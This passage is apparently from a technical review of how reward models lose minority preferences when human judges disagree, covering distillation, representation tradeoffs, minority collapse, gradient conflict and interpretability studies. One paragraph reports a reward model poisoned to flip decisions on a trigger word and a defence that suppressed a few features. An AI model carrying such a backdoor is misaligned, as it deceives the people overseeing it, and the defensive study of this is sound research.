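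The researchers made the teachers disagree by varying a bias about length, rather than by using different groups of people. They trained five reward models as teachers, on comparisons in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and distilled all five into one policy. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, contrary to the standard used for grading, distillation beat two common methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The reward model nearest to the policy often had the opposite bias from the training data. So under this rule, a teacher that contradicts most of the data can influence the policy. Agreement weighting would have prevented this.

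### Copying the spread as well as the average

A student model can preserve disagreement between its teachers if its output can represent it. Fang and colleagues cite work by Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), among others, on compressing an ensemble's predictions into a single network. In one version, the student outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. A reward model that did this would be a distributional reward model.

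In the running example, the teachers' probabilities for A are 88% with weight 0.8 and 12% with weight 0.2. Their weighted mean is 73% and their standard deviation is 30 points. A student could output the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1. Matching this mean and standard deviation gives parameters of about 0.82 and 0.31. Both are below 1, so the curve is high at the two ends and low in the middle, a sign of opposed camps. If every teacher had given A 73%, the curve would be a narrow peak there. A student with one score would have the same margin, 0.99, in both cases.

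Some methods of this type lose the spread. *Bayesian dark knowledge* (Korattikara and co-workers, 2015), which Fang and colleagues also describe, trains the student on the average prediction of many plausible networks. The student's predictions become less certain where the networks differ, but they look the same whether the networks confidently predict opposite outcomes or are all uncertain.

Fang and colleagues describe another approach, Bayesian multi-teacher distillation, which represents the disagreement in a prior distribution over the student's weights. The prior gives high probability to students whose predictions are close to one teacher or another on each example. If the prior is strong enough, it has two peaks on a disputed pair, near 88% and near 12%. Based on the prior alone, the single most probable student is at the higher peak, so it predicts the majority's preference without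 shrinking the margin. To keep the minority's peak, the developer has to sample many students and run them all, which again requires the compute of an ensemble.

How the developer made the teachers also affects what the spread means. Five reward models trained on the same anonymous judgments would all learn roughly the same compromise. A student that copied their outputs perfectly would therefore show almost no spread, even though a fifth of the people disagree with the rest.

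## Would a larger network or a richer representation solve the problem?

A larger network can compute more complicated functions of an answer, but a reward model of any size still gives each answer a single number. If everyone sends the same prompt, the model ranks any two answers the same way for all of them, so when two groups disagree about a pair, the ranking is wrong for one group. A larger network also can't recover information missing from the training data, such as who made each judgment. It helps only when the limit is the number of parameters, for example when a small network can't represent a feature that few people care about.

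Extra capacity does help when prompts give some sign of whose preferences apply. Suppose poorer students often mention part-time jobs or fee waivers when they ask about college. A network that detects these hints can score the answer explaining the Pell Grant higher on their prompts and lower on other students' prompts. One score for each prompt and answer is enough here because the prompts differ. The rest of this section concerns conflicts that the text does not reveal.

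### What a richer representation gains and costs

A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called the representation φ, and computes the score from that list. If two answers have the same representation, they get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart ask in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* whether a richer representation, which distinguishes more answers, always helps.

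They measure excess loss, which is the model's training loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the exact vote share for every pair. The ideal predictor doesn't have to give each answer a single score. They prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ P_r)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p is the actual vote share for a pair, p_φ is the average vote share over all pairs with the same representation, and P_r is the probability that the scores imply. The first term therefore measures the information that the representation discards, and the second measures the error added by forcing the remaining preferences into one score.

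In the earlier example, 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60% of the votes against B and against C, and B gets 100% against C. The table shows each part of the loss for three representations, averaged over the three pairs.

| What the representation tells apart | Information discarded | Cost of one score | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 | 0 | 0.244 |
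| C from the others, but not A from B | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
| All three answers | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

In the second row, A and B look like one answer that beats C with 80% of the votes, and a score margin of ln 4 fits that share perfectly. Distinguishing A from B recovers the missing information, but there are then three vote shares to fit, and the earlier fit showed that no single score can reproduce them. Almost all of the loss from missing information therefore becomes loss from using a single score.

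Dong, Yu and Poupart illustrate the tradeoff with a Condorcet cycle of three answers, in which each answer beats the next with two thirds of the votes. A representation that merges two of the answers has an excess loss of 0.057 per pair. A representation that separates all three has the same excess loss, but all of it comes from giving each answer a single score.

A single score can fit the votes only if they satisfy the earlier rule about multiplying odds. In log-odds, this means that the sum around any loop of three answers is zero. Suppose that each judge in the 60/40 example follows their own ranking only 90% of the time. A then beats B with 58% of the votes, B beats C with 90%, and A beats C with 58%. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.32 + 2.20 − 0.32 = 2.20, not zero, so no single score can match these votes. The votes contain no Condorcet cycle, since the majorities all agree with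 the order A, B, C.

The paper turns the size of this mismatch into a lower bound:

cost of one score ≥ (1/18) × average of κC²

Here C is the sum around the loop, and κ is p(1 − p) for the most one-sided pair in it. If answers are drawn independently and at random, the bound in this example is 0.005, while the actual value is 0.032. The theorem assumes that the scores never imply a more lopsided result than the vote. Dong, Yu and Poupart call this condition mild, but the best-fitting scores here violate it by giving A a 72% chance against C, compared with 58% in the vote. The inequality still holds here, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

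The main theorem combines both parts:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P

The error e is the mean squared difference between the actual vote shares and those visible through the representation. P is a weighted frequency of Condorcet cycles in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least some chosen amount, and ℓ is the log-odds of the smallest majority that counts. If each richer representation keeps everything in the previous one, e can only fall or stay the same. Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that a lower bound on P can then only rise or stay the same, but P itself might fall. The theory also assumes unlimited data and that each judge follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own values.

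They tested the split on simulated judges, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot replies. For the real data, they took representations from small, fixed text encoders and varied how many dimensions the reward model could use. As the dimensions increased, the information loss fell and the loss from using a single score rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

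The tradeoff alone cannot produce that last result. A model can compute any score from eleven dimensions that it could compute from the first ten, so adding a dimension never raises the lowest achievable excess loss. If the measured total rose, either the fitted scores fell short of the best ones or the estimates of the loss were off. In the tests of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, the researchers took the scores from a fixed policy and did not refit them. A richer representation can therefore be harder to use well, but it does not make the best possible single score worse.

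Excess loss also doesn't measure how a minority fares, because the ideal predictor predicts the pooled vote share. In the college-aid example, a model that gives the answer omitting the grant an 80% chance of being preferred has discarded nothing and has zero excess loss, but it still scores that answer higher, to the detriment of the poorer students.

### How many scores would be enough?

Now let the network output several scores per answer and let each group weight them differently. The number of scores needed follows from a table with a row for each group, a column for each pair of answers, and the group's margin in each cell. Here is one with a third group, busy students, who care mostly about length:

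| Group | Omits the grant vs explains it | Short vs long | Short and omits it vs long and explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Poorer students | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Busy students | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Two scores, one for omitting the grant and one for brevity, reproduce all nine margins. The richer students weight them 2 and 1, the poorer students −2 and 1, and the busy students 1 and 3. A single score cannot reproduce the margins, because every row would then have to be a multiple of every other row.

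In general, the smallest number of scores that reproduces the margins exactly is the rank of the table, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. Adding a hundred groups with other mixtures of these two tastes would leave the rank at 2, because the rank depends on how many independent ways people differ, not on how many groups there are. Low-rank personalised reward models such as *LoRe* (2025) rely on this, learning a few shared scores and a set of weights for each user.

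When two groups have exactly opposed preferences, every margin in one row is the negative of the margin in the other. The rank is therefore 1, and a single score is enough if the model can flip its sign for one group. Even complete disagreement requires no extra network capacity, only one bit of information about which group the user belongs to.

The number of answers also limits the rank. With m answers to a prompt, all of a group's margins follow from m − 1 of them, so m − 1 scores are enough for any number of groups. *Real Preferences Under Arbitrary Norms* (2025) proves a similar result for rankings. If people and alternatives are points in space, and each person prefers the nearer of two alternatives, then m − 1 dimensions can represent any set of rankings of m alternatives.

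If only the decisions matter, the network may need far fewer scores. The number it needs is the sign rank, the lowest rank of any table with the same pattern of plus and minus signs. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and 1,000 pairs from different prompts, and each group disagrees with all the others on exactly one pair. If every margin is +1 or −1, the table has rank 1,000, but three scores can reproduce all one million decisions. Two of them place the groups and their pairs around a circle, and the third sets a threshold that only a group's own pair exceeds.

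This compression preserves the decisions but not the margins. A group's margin on its own pair would be about 200,000 times smaller than the largest margin in the table, so a tiny error in training could reverse it. *Revealed Preference Dimension via Matrix Sign Rank* (2018) applies sign rank to a related problem in economics, using it to bound the minimum number of kinds of goods that could account for a pattern of consumer choices.

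Today's networks are already large enough to produce many more scores. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) notes that the final internal state has 2,048 dimensions in Google's small language model Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B. A standard reward model uses only one direction in that space. But each dimension could supply a separate score, and weighted sums of these scores could represent any preference that is a direction in the space.

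However, adding outputs does not guarantee that they will learn the right preferences. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a test in hate-speech classification, where annotators often disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. On the posts they disagreed about, a classifier with a separate output for each annotator scored 54.5%, compared with 57.9% for a model without separate outputs. On posts where annotators agreed, the classifier with separate outputs scored highest of the three models tested, at 82.6%. The test used labels for posts rather than preferences between answers, but the same difficulty probably applies to preferences, since each annotator's output has much less data to learn from than a shared one.

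### Rare classes can collapse in a large network

An image classifier can lose the ability to tell rare classes from one another even when it has more than enough parameters to do so. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) called this minority collapse, which is different from majority collapse.

One study analyzed a simplified network in which training can freely choose the final internal state for each image, as long as the states stay within a limit on their average size. The weights of the last layer, which has one weight vector per class, are also limited. If all classes have the same number of examples, the best solution spreads these vectors as far apart as possible. As some classes become rarer, their vectors move closer together, and beyond a certain ratio of common-class to rare-class examples, they coincide. The network then gives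 all the rare classes the same probability as each other for any image.

The training objective causes the collapse. Common classes account for most of the loss, so when the size of the weights is limited, the network lowers its loss most by separating those classes. In practice, the limit comes from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

Fang, He and colleagues also found the collapse in real networks trained on photographs and on pictures of clothing. In one comparison, they gave each rare class five or six training images and increased the number of images in each common class a thousandfold. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, even though the network had as many examples of them as before. So accuracy on a minority can fall simply because the majority contributes more data.

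Showing the rare images repeatedly helped much more in some settings than in others. When common clothing images outnumbered rare ones 1,000 to 1, accuracy on the rare classes rose from 20.3% to 57.2% in one setting and from 5.5% to 8.1% in another. Repeating the rare images 1,000 times, which balanced the classes exactly, never gave the best result.

The exact threshold appears in Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*. Rare classes collapse when

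λ ≥ √n / N

Here λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and internal states, n is the number of examples in each rare class, and N is the total number of examples. The formula does not include the size of the network because the analysis assumes that the network is wide enough. With five common and five rare classes, 100 examples in each rare class and λ = 0.005, the formula predicts collapse once each common class has 300 examples, a ratio of only 3 to 1. Hong and Ling trained an image network that collapsed at about that point. They also proved that the effect of the imbalance slowly disappears if both kinds of class grow in proportion while the penalty weakens to match.

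Later work extends these results. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives how many examples a class needs to stay distinguishable when internal states cannot be negative. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that rare classes can also collapse in contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together.

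Changing the loss can prevent the collapse without enlarging the network. In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) averaged the loss within each class and then across classes, so that a class with ten examples counts as much as one with 10,000. They proved that the best solution then spreads all classes equally far apart, however unbalanced the data, and gives all the training examples of a class the same internal state. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions about noise, that the network classifies a class with very few examples more accurately if that class's internal states keep some spread.

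These results all concern classification, where each image has one correct label and a perfect network could get every class right. They carry over best to a minority of users who ask questions that others rarely ask, such as questions about a regional custom. Nobody disputes the answers, but a reward model might still fail to distinguish good ones from bad. More examples, weaker weight decay or a reweighted loss could help.

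On a disputed pair, by contrast, reweighting can produce a tie. If a developer knows which judgments come from poorer students and gives the two groups equal total weight, the 80/20 vote becomes 50/50 and the margin between the two grant answers falls to zero. The minority no longer loses every time, but the score still represents neither group's preference.

### Finding what a smaller network has lost

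Developers often shrink a trained network to save compute, for example by pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while the network's output changes for particular inputs. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) gives a method for finding such inputs in image classification. The researchers train many networks with pruning and many without, and count an image as affected if the most common prediction for it differs between the two groups. The method does not require the correct label.

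This makes it well suited to preferences, where a disputed pair has no single correct label. A researcher could prune several copies of a reward model, list the pairs whose decisions flip, and check whether disputed pairs are overrepresented. They might well be, because disagreement shrinks margins and small margins are easier to reverse. Overrepresentation alone would therefore not show that pruning had removed something specific to the minority. The flips would also have to go mostly towards the majority, because flips in both directions would look like random noise.

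### Do conflicting gradients explain the damage?

Another possible limit is interference between groups' training signals. Each group's loss has a gradient, the direction of weight change that increases that loss fastest. If two gradients point in opposite directions, an update that helps one group harms the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed that such conflicts are a main reason networks struggle to learn several tasks at once. Its remedy removes the part of each conflicting gradient that opposes the other.

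*Recon* (2023) found that methods of this kind reduce the number of conflicts only slightly and sometimes increase it. It instead adds capacity where tasks conflict most, by giving each task its own copy of those parameters. But choosing the right copy requires identifying the task, and a reward model with anonymous users has no input that identifies whose preferences to apply.

Both of those papers study multi-task learning in general. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a similar correction to preferences, training language models directly on losses for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It reports better trade-offs than earlier methods and proves that training converges to a point where no small change improves every goal at once. This guarantee barely constrains the result on a disputed pair. If the majority's ideal margin is +2 and the minority's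 is −2, every margin in between meets this condition, so the developer's choice of weights still determines which group wins.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured gradient conflict between preferences most directly, in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on one goal and then on another, and during the second stage they measured the cosine of the angle between the two goals' gradients, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across eight experiments, the cosine ranged from −0.007 to +0.028.

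Training on a second goal could still badly weaken performance on the first. When the model was trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness, its average margin on helpfulness comparisons fell from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of 68.8%. The margin fell most on the comparisons where the model had been most confidently helpful. In the opposite order, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6%. When the goals were compatible, such as following instructions and honesty, training on the second improved performance on the first.

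Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause. They instead suggest gradual drift or a difference in strength between the two training signals. But some of their other results suggest that the goals did conflict. After training on harmlessness alone, the model improved on only 38.1% of helpfulness comparisons, and after training on helpfulness alone, it improved on only 41.1% of harmlessness comparisons (50% means no change). Small opposing components can also add up over the roughly 280 updates in each stage, and the researchers measured the angle between gradients at only five to eight points, in a small set of added weights.

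Their data also contained no direct contradictions. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets shared fewer than 1% of their prompts, and no pair appeared with opposite labels. On disputed pairs, the two groups' gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, as they do in distillation, but an average over thousands of mostly undisputed comparisons could hide this completely. All the experiments used one model size, so they do not show whether a larger network would forget less.

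### Tests of reward models at different sizes

The direct evidence on size is mixed even for overall accuracy. *MOSLIM* (2025) trained reward models with 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters to classify answers by several preferences and their intensity. The larger models were more accurate, and their advantage grew as the classification became more detailed. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of standard reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, improved steadily on three benchmarks as size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

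Neither study separates majority from minority judgments, and a brief search found no published test of how minority accuracy changes with the size of a reward model. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it can rise even as the model matches the minority on fewer disputed pairs. Suppose that 10% of pairs are disputed and 80% of judges belong to the majority. A small model ranks 85% of the undisputed pairs correctly and, because it makes many mistakes, matches the majority on only 70% of the disputed ones. A larger model ranks 90% of the undisputed pairs correctly and fits the pooled votes more closely, so it matches the majority on 95% of the disputed ones.

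| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all judges | 82.7% | 88.7% |
| Minority accuracy, all pairs | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Minority accuracy, disputed pairs | 30% | 5% |

Even for the minority, overall accuracy improves, because the larger model makes fewer mistakes on the pairs where everyone agrees. Only the last row shows the loss. Researchers could test whether real reward models behave like this by training models of several sizes on the same judgments from known groups, then measuring accuracy on the disputed pairs separately for each group.

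## Does a reward model hold internally what its score leaves out?

The last layer of a reward model multiplies each number in the final internal state h by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library, built around this formula, for studying reward models. The score depends only on how far the internal state lies along the direction w, so moving the state at right angles to w does not change the score.

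In the film-review example, a reward model might put all its weight on positive tone, as the majority prefers, while a direction in h that the score ignores still records whether the review is short, as the minority prefers. A probe can show that such information is present, but to show that the score depends on it, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the score changes.

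### Reading preferences with a probe

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on frozen reward models to predict six qualities of an answer. They trained each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers and tested it on about 1,000 more. The table gives the accuracy of the two-label version, in percent, for an ordinary chat model (Llama-3.1-8B), a reward model built on it (GPM) and a smaller reward model (RM-Gemma-2B).

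| Quality | Chat model | GPM | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, though none of them ranks high on all six qualities. The last column casts doubt on most of this evidence. UltraRM-13B, a reward model more than six times larger than the one in that column, has the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, although the paper lists five of them under different qualities. This match is very unlikely unless both probes gave the more common label every time. If so, the last column shows what a probe can score without using the internal state, and GPM clearly exceeds those scores only on harmlessness.

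Even there, the chat model accounts for about 26 of GPM's 36 points above guessing. (One sentence in the paper describes the chat models as trained on preference data, but the comparison makes sense only if they had no such training.) *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar result for people's actual choices. A linear probe on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model not trained as a reward model, picked the preferred reply in about 61% of unseen pairs, and a nonlinear probe did so in about 65%. A successful probe on a reward model therefore proves little until researchers run the same probe on the network that the reward model was trained from.

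Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to train a policy. The correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 for every quality. But more training data could raise both, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores relied on the information the probes found.

They then used the internal states to filter answers out of policy training. They located the centres of the clusters that the states form for each quality, and dropped any answer whose state lay far from every centre. The policy's win rate was 62.5% with this filter, 57.3% with no filter, and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random. The filter could work against a minority. If an answer appeals to a few people for a reason unrelated to the six qualities, its state may lie far from every centre, and the filter would drop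 it.

Probes need labels for the property they predict. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* avoids the need for these labels by subtracting the rejected answer's internal state from the chosen answer's in each comparison, then finding the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction gives a separate score. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first score follows the majority's preference and the others track different qualities.

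However, the method makes little use of what people chose. Reversing a judgment turns a difference z into −z, which lies on the same line through zero. The choices affect the result only through the average difference, so the directions mostly reflect how the answers differ. One direction may well correspond to brevity, but that would not show that anybody in the data wanted brevity.

### What the score contains and what it depends on

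Nadaf shows that reading influence directly from the internal state can be misleading. In a network with 32 layers, the final state is a sum of 65 parts, one from the input and two from each layer. Projecting each part onto w gives its exact share of the score. Nadaf compared these shares with the results of activation patching. This method replaces one part's activations on one answer with its activations on the other, reruns the rest of the network and measures how much the score changes.

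A large share did not reliably mean a large influence. On pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the average rank correlation between the two methods' rankings of the parts was −0.26 for the reward model Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes this to later layers responding to changes in earlier ones and often compensating for them. A part can therefore contribute a lot to the score and still be replaceable, or contribute nothing directly but change what later layers do.

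The preference also forms late in some networks. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers, projected onto w, reached half its final size about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers and between 64% and 78% of the way through ArmoRM's. Earlier layers may represent the same preference along other directions, which this projection would miss.

### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

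*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) is the most detailed study of conflicting criteria inside reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova used six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's preference data, the harmlessness half, and both combined, using three random seeds for each, which gave 54 reward models. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, in percent, on new judgments of the kind it was trained on.

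| Network | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

Training on both criteria always lowered accuracy. In the SmolLM2 family, the drop shrank from about 6 points to 4 and then 1 as the networks grew, but GPT-2 showed no such trend. Size may help because the prompts in this dataset mostly reveal which criterion applies.

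On other tests, the mixed models fell between the specialists. When the right choice was to refuse a dangerous request, the harmlessness models chose correctly 95.8% of the time, the helpfulness models 0.2% and the mixed models 41.6%. When a request only sounded dangerous and the right choice was to answer, the figures were 5.8%, 91.4% and 63.9%. Even where the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists', as expected if they average the two preferences.

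Tanwar and Atanasova also measured how often a mixed model was right on pairs that at least one specialist got right. This share, which they call retention, averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Retention is a demanding measure because if two specialists disagreed on every pair, one of them would be right each time, and a mixed model would have to get every pair right to score 100%.

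A neuron here is one unit in the part of each layer that transforms the state of a single word. For each specialist, the researchers averaged every neuron's activation over examples of its own criterion and kept the top 10%. About half of the neurons on the combined list were selected for both criteria, compared with 30% for random picks from the same layers. A weakness of selecting by average activation is that a neuron that is highly active on any text will appear on both lists, even if it has nothing to do with preferences.

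The researchers then ablated the selected neurons, meaning that they set their activations to zero. This lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12.9 points and raised it on helpfulness tasks by 1.1. For the helpfulness models, accuracy fell by 7.3 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by 5.5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that each set of neurons promotes its own criterion and inhibits the other. The individual tests suggest a simpler explanation:

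| Test | Harmlessness models, before → after | Helpfulness models, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8 → 71.9 | 0.2 → 14.1 |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99.0 → 71.6 | 18.7 → 35.1 |
| Answer requests that only sound dangerous | 5.8 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 70.1 |
| Choose the better of two ordinary replies | 17.8 → 35.4 | 87.4 → 69.0 |

Every figure moves towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing. A model that is almost always wrong about dangerous requests will improve even if ablation only makes its decisions more random. On Anthropic's test data, the three kinds of SmolLM2-1.7B model scored between 48% and 52% after ablation, so these models were guessing. The neurons matter to the score, but this experiment doesn't show that they work against the other criterion.

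Ablating neurons in the mixed models gives more specific evidence. Tanwar and Atanasova divided the neurons into those on both specialists' lists and those on only one. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 50.5 |
| Shared | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Harmlessness only | 59.9 | 49.7 |
| Helpfulness only | 61.0 | 49.6 |

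The shared neurons have by far the largest effect, a loss of 10 points against 1.2 and 0 for the other two groups. If each list holds 10% of all neurons and the overlap is a half, the shared group is twice as large as either of the others, but size alone can't explain the difference in loss.

The harmlessness-only neurons do seem to push a mixed model towards refusing. Without them, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 68.5% on requests that only sound dangerous and from 55.3% to 65.0% on a similar test, but fell by 2 to 6 points on tests that called for a refusal. General damage to the model would instead have pulled accuracy on the first two tests, which called for an answer, down towards 50%. The average effect of removing these neurons is small because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

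To test whether the shared neurons carry opposite signals, the researchers copied those neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored the result +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. On helpfulness tasks, the averages barely differed, at −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones.

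Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two criteria compete for the same neurons. Results on the harmlessness tasks support this, while those on the helpfulness tasks are inconclusive. The measure is noisy. One set of random neurons scored +0.38 on harmlessness tasks, but a second set, used as the baseline for the unshared neurons, scored 0. Ablation hardly changed how GPT-2 large's specialists performed on harmlessness tasks. Results also depended on what replaced the ablated activations. The mixed SmolLM2-360M model scored 50.9% on Anthropic's data when they were replaced with zeros, but 6.7%, far worse than guessing, when they were replaced with each neuron's average activation.

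A network trained on two criteria can keep some internal components for one of them separate, so a reward model might do the same for a minority's preferences. However, both criteria had a large share of the training data, and the prompts showed when each applied. Neither condition holds for the preferences of an anonymous 20% of judges.

### Labelled outputs

ArmoRM computes 19 scores with names such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a small gating network weights them for each prompt to produce the final reward. If the scores measure what their names suggest, they seem to make searching the model's internals unnecessary. An informal audit tested whether they do, and the result depended almost entirely on the test pairs.

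On 800 pairs from Anthropic's data, the verbosity output gave the chosen answer the higher score only 39% of the time, and the complexity output 38%. The audit then used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated several qualities of each answer separately, and selected pairs that differed mainly in one quality. On these, the verbosity output ranked 95% of pairs correctly and the complexity output 86%, though only 35 pairs tested complexity. The helpfulness output ranked 67% correctly, compared with 43% on Anthropic's data. The outputs were the same in both tests. An accurate measure of length won't predict people's choices if they don't consistently want longer answers.

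Results for the other outputs deserve less weight, because the audit uses some names, such as "engagement", that are missing from ArmoRM's published list. The audit also found that probes could predict from the final state, with 74% to 92% accuracy, whether each output was above its median. ArmoRM computes every output as a weighted sum of that same state, so the probes' accuracy is not evidence that the labels are right.

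The same caution applies to an output a developer has labelled with a group's name. Testing it on ordinary preference data could make a good output look useless or a poor one look adequate. The test needs pairs that isolate what the group disagrees about.

### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

Neurons and labelled outputs are both awkward units of analysis, because one neuron usually takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It expands the internal state h into a much longer list of features z, most of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the state from that list. In its basic form:

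z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂, loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. Each feature corresponds to a direction d in the internal state, and Nadaf points out that w · d gives the feature's direct effect on the score. A feature with w · d = 0 in the final state would be readable but have no effect on the score.

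*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this tool to cases where a reward model reverses its decision after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase or an added sentence calling the worse answer "helpful and safe". The study assumes people rank the answers the same way before and after the change, so it concerns inconsistency in the model rather than disagreement between groups of people.

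The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase answers until the reward model's decision flipped, then trained a classifier to tell the altered pairs from the originals. With a Skywork model and Anthropic's harmlessness data, the classifier scored 50.9% using the model's ordinary internal states and 94.6% using sparse features. It may have succeeded partly by recognising GPT-4o's style.

This gap means that a failed probe is weak evidence that a minority's preference is missing from the model. The sparse features come entirely from the internal states, so the information was in the network even though the ordinary probe did no better than guessing. The comparison isn't quite equal, because both versions average over all the words in an answer, and taking that average before extracting features can lose information.

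The problem was also much easier to detect than to fix. Suppressing the suspicious features restored the right decision on 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs, and a learned correction to the score restored it on 20.5%. On the pairs with inserted sentences, the correction restored 81.3%. In a reward model poisoned to reverse its decisions whenever a trigger word appeared, suppressing a few features restored 95.1%. A signal is easy to remove only if it is concentrated in a few features, and a minority's taste may or may not be.

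### Does combining internal states recover what the scores lose?

If internal states hold more than scores do, combining the internal states of several reward models should work better than averaging their scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CSPF* with three frozen reward models: Skywork, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. Their method translates each model's internal state into a common format and splits it into a part that should match the other models and a part specific to that model. A new output layer then computes one score from all the parts. They trained the added layers on people's choices between chatbot replies from LM-Arena, a public comparison site, and also tested them on a separate collection called PPE.

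| Method | LM-Arena accuracy | PPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's own score | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Average of the three models' scores | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned on LM-Arena | 66.3% | 59.8% |
| New output layers on Skywork's internal state | 66.8% | 61.2% |
| CSPF, all three internal states | 68.0% | 61.7% |

CSPF beats score averaging by 11.5 points on LM-Arena. But averaging involved no training on people's choices from that site, and new layers on Skywork alone give 10.3 of those points. Adding the other two models' internal states contributes 1.2 points on LM-Arena and 0.5 on PPE. Adding a fourth model or more lowered accuracy. A fairer test would also train a weighted combination of the three scores on the same data.

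Comparing layers gives more direct evidence that the network loses some information near its end. With only the state at the last word, accuracy on PPE was 61.0% using a layer three quarters of the way through and 60.0% using the final layer. On LM-Arena, the best layer was slightly earlier still and beat the final one by 0.9 points. The loss is small, at least for predicting what people choose overall.

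None of this recovers a minority's preferences. The LM-Arena votes used here are anonymous, so the new output layers learn another pooled score. The "private" part of each representation is specific to a reward model, not to a group of people. Zhang and colleagues say that the method does not recover explicit human criteria. A developer with labelled groups could train separate output layers on the same internal states to test whether those states contain enough information to serve each group.

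### An experiment with a known minority

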